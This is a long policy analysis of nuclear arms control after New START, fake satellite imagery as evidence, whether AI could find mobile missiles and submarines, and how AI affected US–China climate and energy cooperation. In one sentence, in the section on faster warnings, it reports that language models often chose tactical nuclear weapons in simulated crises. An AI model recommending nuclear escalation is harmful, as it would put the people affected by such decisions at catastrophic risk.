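None of these reports describes a government changing a military or diplomatic decision because of a fake satellite image. Officials might hide such a mistake, but the known harm was mainly to public understanding. The accusation of fakery over Minab did not prevent an official inquiry. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes widespread reports that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike.

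Fakes can change official decisions when officials have to act before they can check the evidence. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, an AI-generated photograph of a badly damaged bridge led Network Rail to halt trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. False claims that something is fake can also have serious effects. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

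### Disputes that needed no AI

Governments rejected strong evidence long before AI could generate images. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) linked the sarin's chemistry to Syria's stockpile and concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the conclusion and vetoed attempts to renew the investigators' mandate.

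The OPCW's members then gave its staff the power to identify culprits. In 2023 these investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia maintained that the attack was staged, and Russia promoted objections from two former inspectors. OPCW members had already suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after an earlier report blamed it for other attacks, but they could not make Russia accept the evidence or stop protecting its ally.

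A government can make an accusation that no trusted body can settle, as Russia did in March 2022 when it alleged that the United States was funding a biological weapons programme at laboratories in Ukraine. The laboratories were real, and the United States had openly supported them through a programme to reduce biological threats. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

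In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. It based the accusation on a false interpretation of real contracts and research, so detecting fakes would not have resolved the dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could have visited the sites and reported on them. Its members discussed the accusation in September without reaching a consensus. In November the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

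Genuine satellite images can also mislead. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council real photographs as evidence of chemical weapons that Iraq did not have. And forgers don't need AI to fake images. According to DW, Russia faked satellite imagery after a Malaysian airliner was shot down in 2014.

These cases suggest that political will is usually a bigger obstacle than fabrication. In the earlier example, a government that trusts the accused and thinks a violation is only 1% likely would raise that estimate to just 29% after seeing the image, even if forgery were rare. An ally with reasons to protect the accused may refuse to act even when it is 99% sure of a violation. Better authentication helps most with governments that are undecided and willing to change their minds.

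Fabrication still matters because it gives a government that doesn't want to act a respectable excuse, and because checking evidence takes time. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a claim of fakery before the International Criminal Court can help the accused even if it doesn't persuade the judges. The same tactic could delay a treaty's compliance body. A four-day delay matters little in a dispute over a silo that takes months to build, but it could be disastrous during a nuclear alert.

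### Defences and their limits

**Using several independent satellites** is one defence against forgery. If forgery has cut the probability in the example to 50%, a second image of the same quality from an independent source raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%, but two copies from the same forger add nothing. This defence has already worked. When pictures of a fire at the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, appeared online, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to show that they were fake.

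But companies may not be independent of the governments in a dispute. In April 2026 the American firm Planet Labs stopped releasing images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region after the US government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The firm had earlier imposed a 14-day delay to keep adversaries from using the pictures in attacks. That concern is legitimate, but the shortage of real images left more room for fakes. By July, Planet had released some new pictures of damaged Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). A treaty that relied on commercial satellites would need suppliers in several countries and a promise to keep releasing images in a crisis.

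**Signed imagery and provenance records.** A satellite operator can compute a short digital fingerprint of each image and sign the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. A provenance record adds when and where the image originated and any later edits.

A valid signature proves that the file came unchanged from whoever holds the key. It does not prove that the launcher in the picture is real, that the caption is right or that the keyholder is honest, and a government can sign its own forgery. Social media platforms often strip the records when users upload a picture, and many genuine images never had a signature. If courts and governments came to expect one, they might dismiss the only photograph a witness managed to take. A detailed record could also expose witnesses to arrest, so Alimardani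 and Rigot recommend tools that let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

A **chain of custody** is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, from collection to analysis. OPCW inspectors seal samples and send them to more than one laboratory, so that a single dishonest employee cannot easily change the result. But the record covers only what happens after collection. At Douma, inspectors did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack, which allowed each side to accuse the other of tampering with the site.

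Inspectors can walk around a building, take samples and interview people, which makes a single forged image much less important. But they need permission to enter, and governments have to accept their findings. An inspectorate covered Syria, but a powerful ally rejected its conclusions. There was no inspectorate for the dispute over Ukraine's laboratories. A country that expects to be accused has some reason to accept inspectors in advance, because they could clear it if someone fabricated evidence of a violation.

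### Checking nuclear threats with open images

Public satellite images can also make false statements harder to sustain. The Loop describes how Jamie Withorne, a researcher in Oslo, compared Russia's nuclear threats with the number of missile submarines at Gadzhiyevo, the submarines' main northern port. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, an optical image showed five of the seven operational submarines in port. Three days later, a radar image taken through cloud probably showed two.

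Only one or two were in port on 24 October 2022, during alarm over a possible "dirty bomb" attack in Ukraine. When the threats resumed in March 2023, the number in port was normal. Withorne concludes that the images supported the view that the 2022 threats were serious and helped discredit those in 2023.

The European Union publishes the satellite data, so anyone can download the original instead of trusting a picture on social media, which makes a forgery much easier to expose. But three episodes are too few to show how well submarine movements predict a government's intentions, and the October departures coincided with a nuclear exercise. A leader could also send the submarines to sea to make a bluff convincing, and genuine satellite images would then show an empty port.

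## The negotiating record on nuclear arms control since New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States was not accusing Russia of any large violation of the treaty's limits. Other disputes had already ended inspections and then the chances of renewal. AI had little to do with those disputes, but it could make a replacement treaty harder to agree on if it leads governments to doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

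### What the treaty limited

New START took effect in February 2011. It capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550. It also limited each side to 800 launchers, deployed or not, so that neither could suddenly field hundreds of spares. Because the treaty counted every bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, both countries could deploy more than 1,550 warheads without breaking the rules. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026) cites estimates of 1,770 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,718 for Russia, including those stored at bomber bases.

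Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. The US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) also listed regular exchanges of data on the number and location of weapons. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could check against the declared data. The two sides shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year. A joint commission met to discuss complaints.

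### From suspension to expiry

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Later that year the first Trump administration offered Russia a short extension in return for a warhead freeze and new verification measures, which Russia refused. In early 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the treaty by five years, the most it allowed.

The two governments then held three meetings on strategic stability, but Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. For Russia to return, the United States had to end its support for Ukraine and future talks had to involve Britain and France, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

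Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. Russia still promised to respect the numerical limits. With no inspectors in Russia, American officials relied on national technical means. They later concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer included no inspections. In the speech, transcribed in the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025), he warned that American missile defences, including interceptors in space, could undo the offer, but he did not mention AI.

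Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally answered it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty ended. On the day it expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. State Department's senior arms control official, objected that New START had left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. He said a future agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including new types, and address China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not negotiate "at this stage", because the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States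 did.

Such informal restraint could end quickly. The table gives Knox's estimates of how many warheads each country had deployed in January 2026 and how many it could deploy from existing stocks.

| Weapons | United States: deployed | United States: possible | Russia: deployed | Russia: possible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 | Months |
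| Land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 | Years |

These are upper limits. FAS thinks the United States would probably add 400–500 warheads to its submarines rather than 950, because commanders have fewer ways to use a fully loaded missile. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that the expiry is unlikely to set off an immediate arms race, since both governments seem confident they could retaliate after a first strike.

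### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row at which the parties failed to agree on a final document.

The immediate obstacle at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a line in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five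 nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. They worked together to weaken the draft, which lost its reference to a successor to New START.

An early draft also mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and the danger of mixing conventional forces with nuclear ones. Both references were gone by the end, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. AI was therefore one of the disputed subjects, but there is no sign that the conference would have reached consensus if states had agreed on it.

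The United States pressed for multilateral talks at the conference. China's representative called the proposal an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said China had "no interest" in it.

### Two sentences from Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point declaration. Three points concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth was two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated a familiar statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text.

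They set no limits on weapons and did not address who would meet, when, or how anyone would verify a future agreement. They did not mention AI or missile defence. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that they also left out Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan, although Trump and Putin had both raised Ukraine in the meeting.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and added that they wanted progress on disarmament. The five have held a joint dialogue since 2010, most recently in October 2026. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear limits, called the Shenzhen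 promise useful but "woefully insufficient".

The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He did say that three-way meetings between the leaders might bring detailed work closer. A month earlier, he had seen no basis for renewing arms control talks with Washington, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026), so the summit had apparently changed little.

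China gave one possible sign of movement. In comments released before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first. But Trump's account that morning suggests that the demand remains. He told Fox News that China would ask the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for halting its own build-up.

### Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

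Nuclear deterrence requires each country to believe that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Silos are easy to find, so nuclear powers also put missiles on trucks and submarines. AI could make these easier to find by combining satellite images, radio signals and commercial data much faster than people can.

Suppose a missile truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. An attacker photographs it, takes 30 minutes to interpret the image, and fires a missile that takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The truck could by then be anywhere within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI makes the interpretation almost instantaneous, the area shrinks to about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys trucks over 50 square kilometres, the attacker still needs 56 warheads to be sure of hitting one truck, though roads and mountains would narrow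 the search. To do much better, the attacker has to keep watching the truck and redirect weapons in flight, or have weapons much closer to it.

The public evidence that anyone can track mobile missile launchers is weak, partly because governments keep their best tracking systems secret. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers, and investigators could not confirm that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since then. The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about "digital exhaust", the traces that phones, vehicles and suppliers leave in commercial databases. They cite a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, which Russia blamed on the soldiers' use of mobile phones. But a country can train its nuclear missile crews to leave their phones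 behind.

Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound. Suppose a submarine patrols 5 million square kilometres and a sensor can hear it from 10 kilometres away. Covering the whole area would take about 16,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range by picking fainter sounds out of the noise, about 4,000 would be enough. But software cannot recover a sound that never reaches the sensor, and somebody would still have to build, power and connect thousands of sensors without the other side noticing.

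An attacker also has to find nearly every weapon. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and each has a 90% chance of being found and destroyed, about ten will survive, and the chance that none does is less than one in 30,000. With only 20 launchers, the chance that none survives is 12%. Smaller arsenals therefore have more to fear from better tracking. (Both figures assume that the launchers' fates are independent. A rival that broke into the communications network controlling all of them might find them all at once.)

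Belief that a rival can track a country's launchers is enough to drive an arms race, even if the rival lacks the tracking ability that a successful first strike would require. A country that wants ten surviving launchers needs 100 if it expects to lose 90% of them, but 200 if it expects to lose 95%. Launchers take years to build, so its government has to decide how many to build before anyone knows how well the rival's system works. Missile defence adds to the pressure to build more, because if interceptors can stop eight of the ten missiles that survive, only two get through.

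### Faster warnings and faster decisions

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose officers need 12 minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and sending an order to retaliate takes 8. The president would then have 10 minutes to decide. If AI shortened detection and confirmation to 4 minutes, the president would have 18.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) expects AI to leave less time for human judgment. Military leaders want faster information to gain an advantage over a rival, and if both sides speed up, each may feel it has to act sooner. Kimball also warns that commanders might receive software-generated lists of options that leave out creative ways to avoid escalation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own, would make this worse.

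Language models often used tactical nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but this is weak evidence of what would happen in a real command post, where people make the decision. False warnings are a better-documented danger. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. An AI system might have reasoned the same way, but it would have had no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

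Shaw and colleagues argue that keeping a person in charge is not enough to guard against this, because a president can make "good decisions based on bad information". An opponent might forge messages from trusted officials or corrupt the data behind a briefing. One of the interviewed experts warned that a polished AI-written briefing could make a president assume that staff had already checked it carefully. The extra eight minutes in the example depend on a system that works, but the harm can occur even if people only believe it does.

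### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Many countries use the same satellites, radars and communication lines for conventional and nuclear operations, which specialists call entanglement. An AI targeting system might recommend destroying a radio station because it directs aircraft on conventional missions, without detecting that it also carries nuclear orders. The other side could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

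Recent wars provide some evidence of how governments react to attacks on nuclear-related targets. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones launched from civilian trucks to attack five Russian air bases, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its conflict with Pakistan that year. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons.

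This is a good reason not to assume that every such attack would escalate. But neither attack came close to disarming the other side, so both governments could safely wait. A strike that blinded a country's warning radars during a major war would leave its leaders much less confident that waiting was safe. Entanglement becomes dangerous when a real attack or intrusion occurs, but whether it leads to nuclear war depends on what the victim thinks the attacker intended.

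### Fear of a sudden lead

A government might also fear that its rival is about to develop AI good enough to find hidden missiles, disable nuclear command systems or greatly improve missile defences. In July 2026 leading AI developers said they could be close to automating AI research, which would make a rival's future abilities harder to predict. A state that expects to be much weaker in two years has a reason to build more weapons now, or in the worst case to attack while it still can. Its rival cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage it does not yet have, which is known as a commitment problem.

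There is no technical evidence that such a lead would make a nuclear arsenal useless. Even a brilliant design for a submarine-tracking network would still have to be built in factories and shipyards. The United States has struggled for a decade to expand production of plutonium cores for its warheads. In 2015 Congress ordered it to be able to make 80 a year by 2030, and Knox sees no hope of it meeting that goal. Manufacturing is less of an obstacle for cyberattacks, which need little new hardware. Fear of a rival's lead depends less on real capability than the other ways AI could unsettle deterrence, because a government could act on that fear even if the rival's project would have failed.

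### The case that AI steadies deterrence

AI could also make a first strike less tempting. Better analysis could distinguish missile launches from rocket tests and reflections, and find inconsistencies between radar and satellite data before an alarm reaches a president. Officials who trust their warning system have less reason to assume the worst during a crisis. Experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues listed more reliable warning and more resilient deterrence among the opportunities AI offers.

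The country hiding its weapons can also use AI to plan less predictable patrols, build more convincing decoys and detect intrusions into its own networks. Its task is also easier, because a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack, while the attacker has to find almost all of the weapons.

AI that works as intended therefore probably strengthens deterrence about as often as it weakens it, at least between countries with large and varied arsenals. Exaggerated beliefs about what AI can do are likely to cause more damage in the next few years than the systems themselves. Governments boast about their weapons and conceal the flaws, and a military planner who overestimates a rival is usually less likely to be criticized than one who underestimates it.

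### How much of the collapse AI explains

No official named AI as the reason for any of the main steps in the collapse of New START. Russia said it suspended the treaty because of Western hostility over Ukraine, and the timing supports this explanation. The United States had ended the strategic stability talks after the invasion, and Russia suspended the treaty a year later. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, names the war and American concern about China as key obstacles to extending the treaty.

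Russia was still fighting when it offered to keep the limits, so the war does not explain why they lapsed. The United States did not answer the offer. DiNanno's explanation was that the old limits did not cover Russia's short-range weapons or any of China's weapons. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. But the United States could still have negotiated with China during a one-year freeze, and Trump had said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia alone. China's build-up encouraged the United States to let the limits lapse but did not force it to.

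Missile defence mattered less to New START's expiry than to the prospects for a new treaty. In May 2025, Trump presented plans for Golden Dome, a missile shield that would include interceptors in space, and Putin still made the offer four months later. Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability* that the two countries called the project "a clear threat to strategic stability" in a joint statement in May 2026. China has more reason to worry than Russia because fewer of its missiles would survive a first strike, so the shield would have fewer to stop.

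AI may have played some part that officials did not mention. Missile defence relies heavily on software to track many objects at once, and governments rarely admit fearing for their own deterrent. After Shenzhen, Ryabkov said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons, which might include AI, were appearing. Even without AI, however, Russia would almost certainly have suspended the treaty over Ukraine, and American officials would still have objected to China's build-up. Without the war, the talks that began in 2021 might have continued and inspections might have resumed. AI had very little to do with the end of New START, although it may have a little more to do with why a replacement will be difficult.

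Russia and China also link nuclear talks to other disputes. Ryabkov has rejected "compartmentalization", in which Russia and the United States discuss nuclear weapons separately from their other quarrels. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Better sensors would not resolve those disputes.

### Freezing, expanding or explaining

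In Arms Control Today, Kimball proposes that all five NPT nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. On AI, he wants a formal commitment to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which would go beyond the general pledges the United States and China have made. He also proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, regular reports on military uses of AI, and independent audits.

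Opponents of new limits think a freeze would hold the United States to a level designed for one major rival when it now faces two. The 2010 limits allowed it and Russia 1,550 warheads each. If China also deployed 1,000, the United States would face a combined 2,550. Some members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that Russia could not be trusted and that an unenforceable agreement added nothing to American security. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions while continuing its build-up.

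Adding the two arsenals together exaggerates the problem, because deterrence depends on how many American weapons would survive, not on matching every rival's total. Expanding the American arsenal could also backfire. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States began to exceed the old limits. The opponents have a stronger case on enforcement, because Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges for political reasons and faced few consequences.

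Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts more weight on misunderstanding, arguing in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that widening gaps in perception shape the US–China nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. Zhang offers a possible example. Many in Washington see China's build-up as a race for parity, while Chinese sources suggest that its leaders are adjusting the force to a new main adversary, as they have done since the 1960s. If Zhao is right, a freeze would help less, at least at first, than each side explaining what its weapons are for.

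AI makes such explanations more necessary and harder to believe, because neither country can see the software the other uses to search for its submarines.

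## The record of US–China cooperation on climate, health and nuclear risk

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that AI developers need. The two countries are the largest emitters of greenhouse gases and hold two of the three largest nuclear arsenals, so a dispute over AI could do great harm if it stopped them from cooperating on other dangers. So far the dispute seems to have stopped very little of that cooperation. Taiwan and American domestic politics explain most of the breakdowns, while AI has had a clearer effect on energy policy and on access to biological data.

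### How to recognise spillover

Spillover here means that the dispute over AI and chips reduces cooperation on a separate danger. If spillover is occurring, cooperation should tend to worsen after Washington tightens its chip controls and recover after it loosens them. Officials may also cite the dispute as a reason for cooperating less, although they have motives to hide some reasons and exaggerate others. If the same kind of breakdown happened before the chip controls, AI was probably not needed to cause it.

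| Date | Chip controls | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | | China suspends climate talks |
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips | |
| November 2022 | | Leaders agree to resume climate talks |
| October 2023 | US tightens the restrictions | |
| November 2023 | | Nuclear talks and a joint climate statement |
| July 2024 | | China puts nuclear talks on hold |
| December 2024 | US adds limits on memory chips for AI | The two countries renew a narrower science agreement |
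| January 2025 | | Trump orders exits from the Paris Agreement and WHO |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let China buy a stronger chip | |
| January 2026 | | Trump orders an exit from the UN climate convention |

The timing mostly counts against the idea that US chip controls harmed cooperation in these areas. Cooperation improved within six weeks of the first controls and within three weeks of the second round. It worsened in January 2026, a month after Trump relaxed the controls.

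This is weak evidence by itself, since diplomats arrange meetings months ahead and resentment can build slowly. China suspended the nuclear talks nine months after the October 2023 controls, which is a plausible gap for a delayed reaction. The two countries might also have cooperated more without the dispute over chips.

### Climate talks and the visit to Taiwan

The US and China issued joint climate statements in April and November 2021. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China considers part of its territory. China responded with eight measures, which its foreign ministry listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five subjects, including drug trafficking and climate change.

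This was a clear case of issue linkage, but the dispute was over Taiwan. None of the eight measures concerned technology, and the chip controls came two months later.

Biden and Xi met for four hours in Bali that November and agreed to resume formal cooperation on climate, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) reported that their disputes over trade and technology were still unsettled. China was willing to discuss climate change five weeks after the United States cut off China's access to the best AI chips.

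The climate envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua met in Beijing in July 2023 and at Sunnylands, an estate in California, in November. In *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, Li describes their agreement as the culmination of a series of contacts that also included a climate-themed trip to China by California's governor. The US had tightened its chip controls less than three weeks before the Sunnylands meeting.

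The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) set up a working group on subjects such as methane and forests. Each country also aimed to advance at least five large carbon-capture projects by 2030. Most importantly, both countries promised that their climate pledges for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had concentrated on carbon dioxide.

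China kept that promise in September 2025, when Xi announced that it would cut emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. By then Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and the dispute over AI chips was almost three years old. The cut was smaller than many analysts had hoped, and China might have covered all gases without the Sunnylands Statement, because the 2023 UN climate summit encouraged every country to do so. But the chip dispute did not prevent China from following through.

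### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

American domestic politics did far more damage to climate cooperation. In *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump justified leaving the Paris Agreement by arguing that such agreements could burden the American economy and send taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it. He mentioned neither AI nor competition with China.

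In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The administration complained that many of them promoted "radical climate policies" and "global governance" (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). The full list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Since the list includes bodies with so little connection to AI, worry about losing an AI race is unlikely to have been the main reason for the withdrawals.

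Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement in both terms, as SBS's *Trump pulls out of UN climate agreement* reports. He announced the first exit in 2017, five years before the chip controls. He also suspended the climate dialogue with China, which Biden revived in 2021, according to a 2022 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, *Climate talks after the Xi Biden meeting in Bali*.

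Biden's administration introduced the chip controls and negotiated the Sunnylands Statement, so being tough on AI did not require abandoning climate cooperation. Democrats still hold both positions. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that Democratic politicians at the November 2026 climate summit promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), their delegation included 18 House members, but the visit could not change the country's status. If the presidency changes parties in 2029, climate cooperation may well revive while the rivalry over AI continues.

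### Does the AI race require more coal and gas?

AI has had more influence on American energy policy than on climate diplomacy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* argues that the United States needs vastly more electricity to win a race for AI dominance, and that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan also rejects "radical climate dogma" and calls for preventing the "premature decommissioning" of power plants, according to Utility Dive.

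The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double today's figure, assuming governments follow their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In the United States, the Department of Energy has warned that AI data centres will take half of all new electric power by 2030, MeriTalk reported. Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), expects data centres to use 10% of American electricity within ten years, up from 3–4%, according to WMBD Radio.

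The effect on emissions depends on the fuel. Doubling to 1,000 TWh would add about 500 TWh. If all of it came from coal, at 0.95 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour, it would add about 475 million tonnes a year, or 0.8% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions. Gas, at around 0.4 tonnes, would add about 200 million tonnes, or 0.3%. Wind, solar and nuclear power would add almost nothing while running. The extra demand is significant but much too small to decide whether the world meets its climate goals. It could do more harm if it is used to justify weakening rules that cover the whole power industry.

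Trump has cited AI's demand for power to justify supporting coal. In an April 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that the country would need coal to power new factories and AI data centres, and he gave three cabinet departments 60 days to identify regions where coal-powered infrastructure could supply data centres. He had also declared an "energy emergency" to justify keeping old coal plants open, and he has promised to remove obstacles to meeting demand from AI, as Volcovici reported when the administration repealed stricter limits on mercury from coal plants.

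In January 2026 EPA also weakened limits on smog-forming nitrogen oxides from new gas plants, which the administration considers essential to building data centres, according to *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* (Reilly, 2026). When Zeldin proposed repealing carbon limits for power plants, he said the country needed more gas and coal power to become "the AI capital of the world". EPA later sent the final repeal to the White House for review, according to E&E News' *Power plant rule repeal enters White House review*.

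Those carbon limits would have prevented a billion tonnes of emissions by 2047, an average of about 45 million tonnes a year, or less than 1% of current American emissions. The environmental group NRDC doubts that the repeal will survive in court, and its *Cheat Sheet on the EPA's Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* calls the repeal's technical and legal analysis unsound.

Other parts of the rollback had little to do with AI. In February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles. Weaker vehicle standards do not make data centres easier to run. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the rescission the largest deregulation in American history. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency relied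 on legal arguments and did not dispute the science.

The argument for fossil power is strongest for plants that already exist. An old coal plant can supply a data centre day and night without waiting for a new grid connection. But it may be expensive. Volcovici cites research by the firm Energy Innovation, which found that the costs of coal plants rose 28% between 2021 and 2024.

The argument is weaker for new plants. *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, by the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, says that wind, solar and batteries are the cheapest and fastest way to power data centres, and that large technology companies lobbied to keep the tax credits for renewables. Congress cut those credits in 2025 with Trump's support. A government that only wanted the most electricity as quickly as possible would probably have kept them.

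Trump also tried to rescue the coal industry in his first term, before data centres were a major concern. AI probably gave him a better argument for policies he already favoured, and it may have persuaded some officials and companies who would otherwise have opposed them. That second effect would be a spillover from AI to climate policy, but nobody has measured it.

### Competition that lowers emissions

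Rivalry can also reduce emissions without any agreement. In the example of ten countries that share an atmosphere, a cut costs each country 1 unit and brings it only 0.3 in benefits, so no country acts alone. If competing manufacturers brought the cost down to 0.2, each country would gain 0.1 from cutting even if no other country did, so all ten would cut their emissions out of self-interest.

China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, and fierce competition among its factories has made them cheap everywhere. Biden's 2022 climate law subsidised American factories, partly to help them catch up with China's. Cheap equipment also makes it easier for other countries to set climate targets. Although the 2026 climate summit failed to adopt its main text, around 80 countries signed up to a separate goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief.

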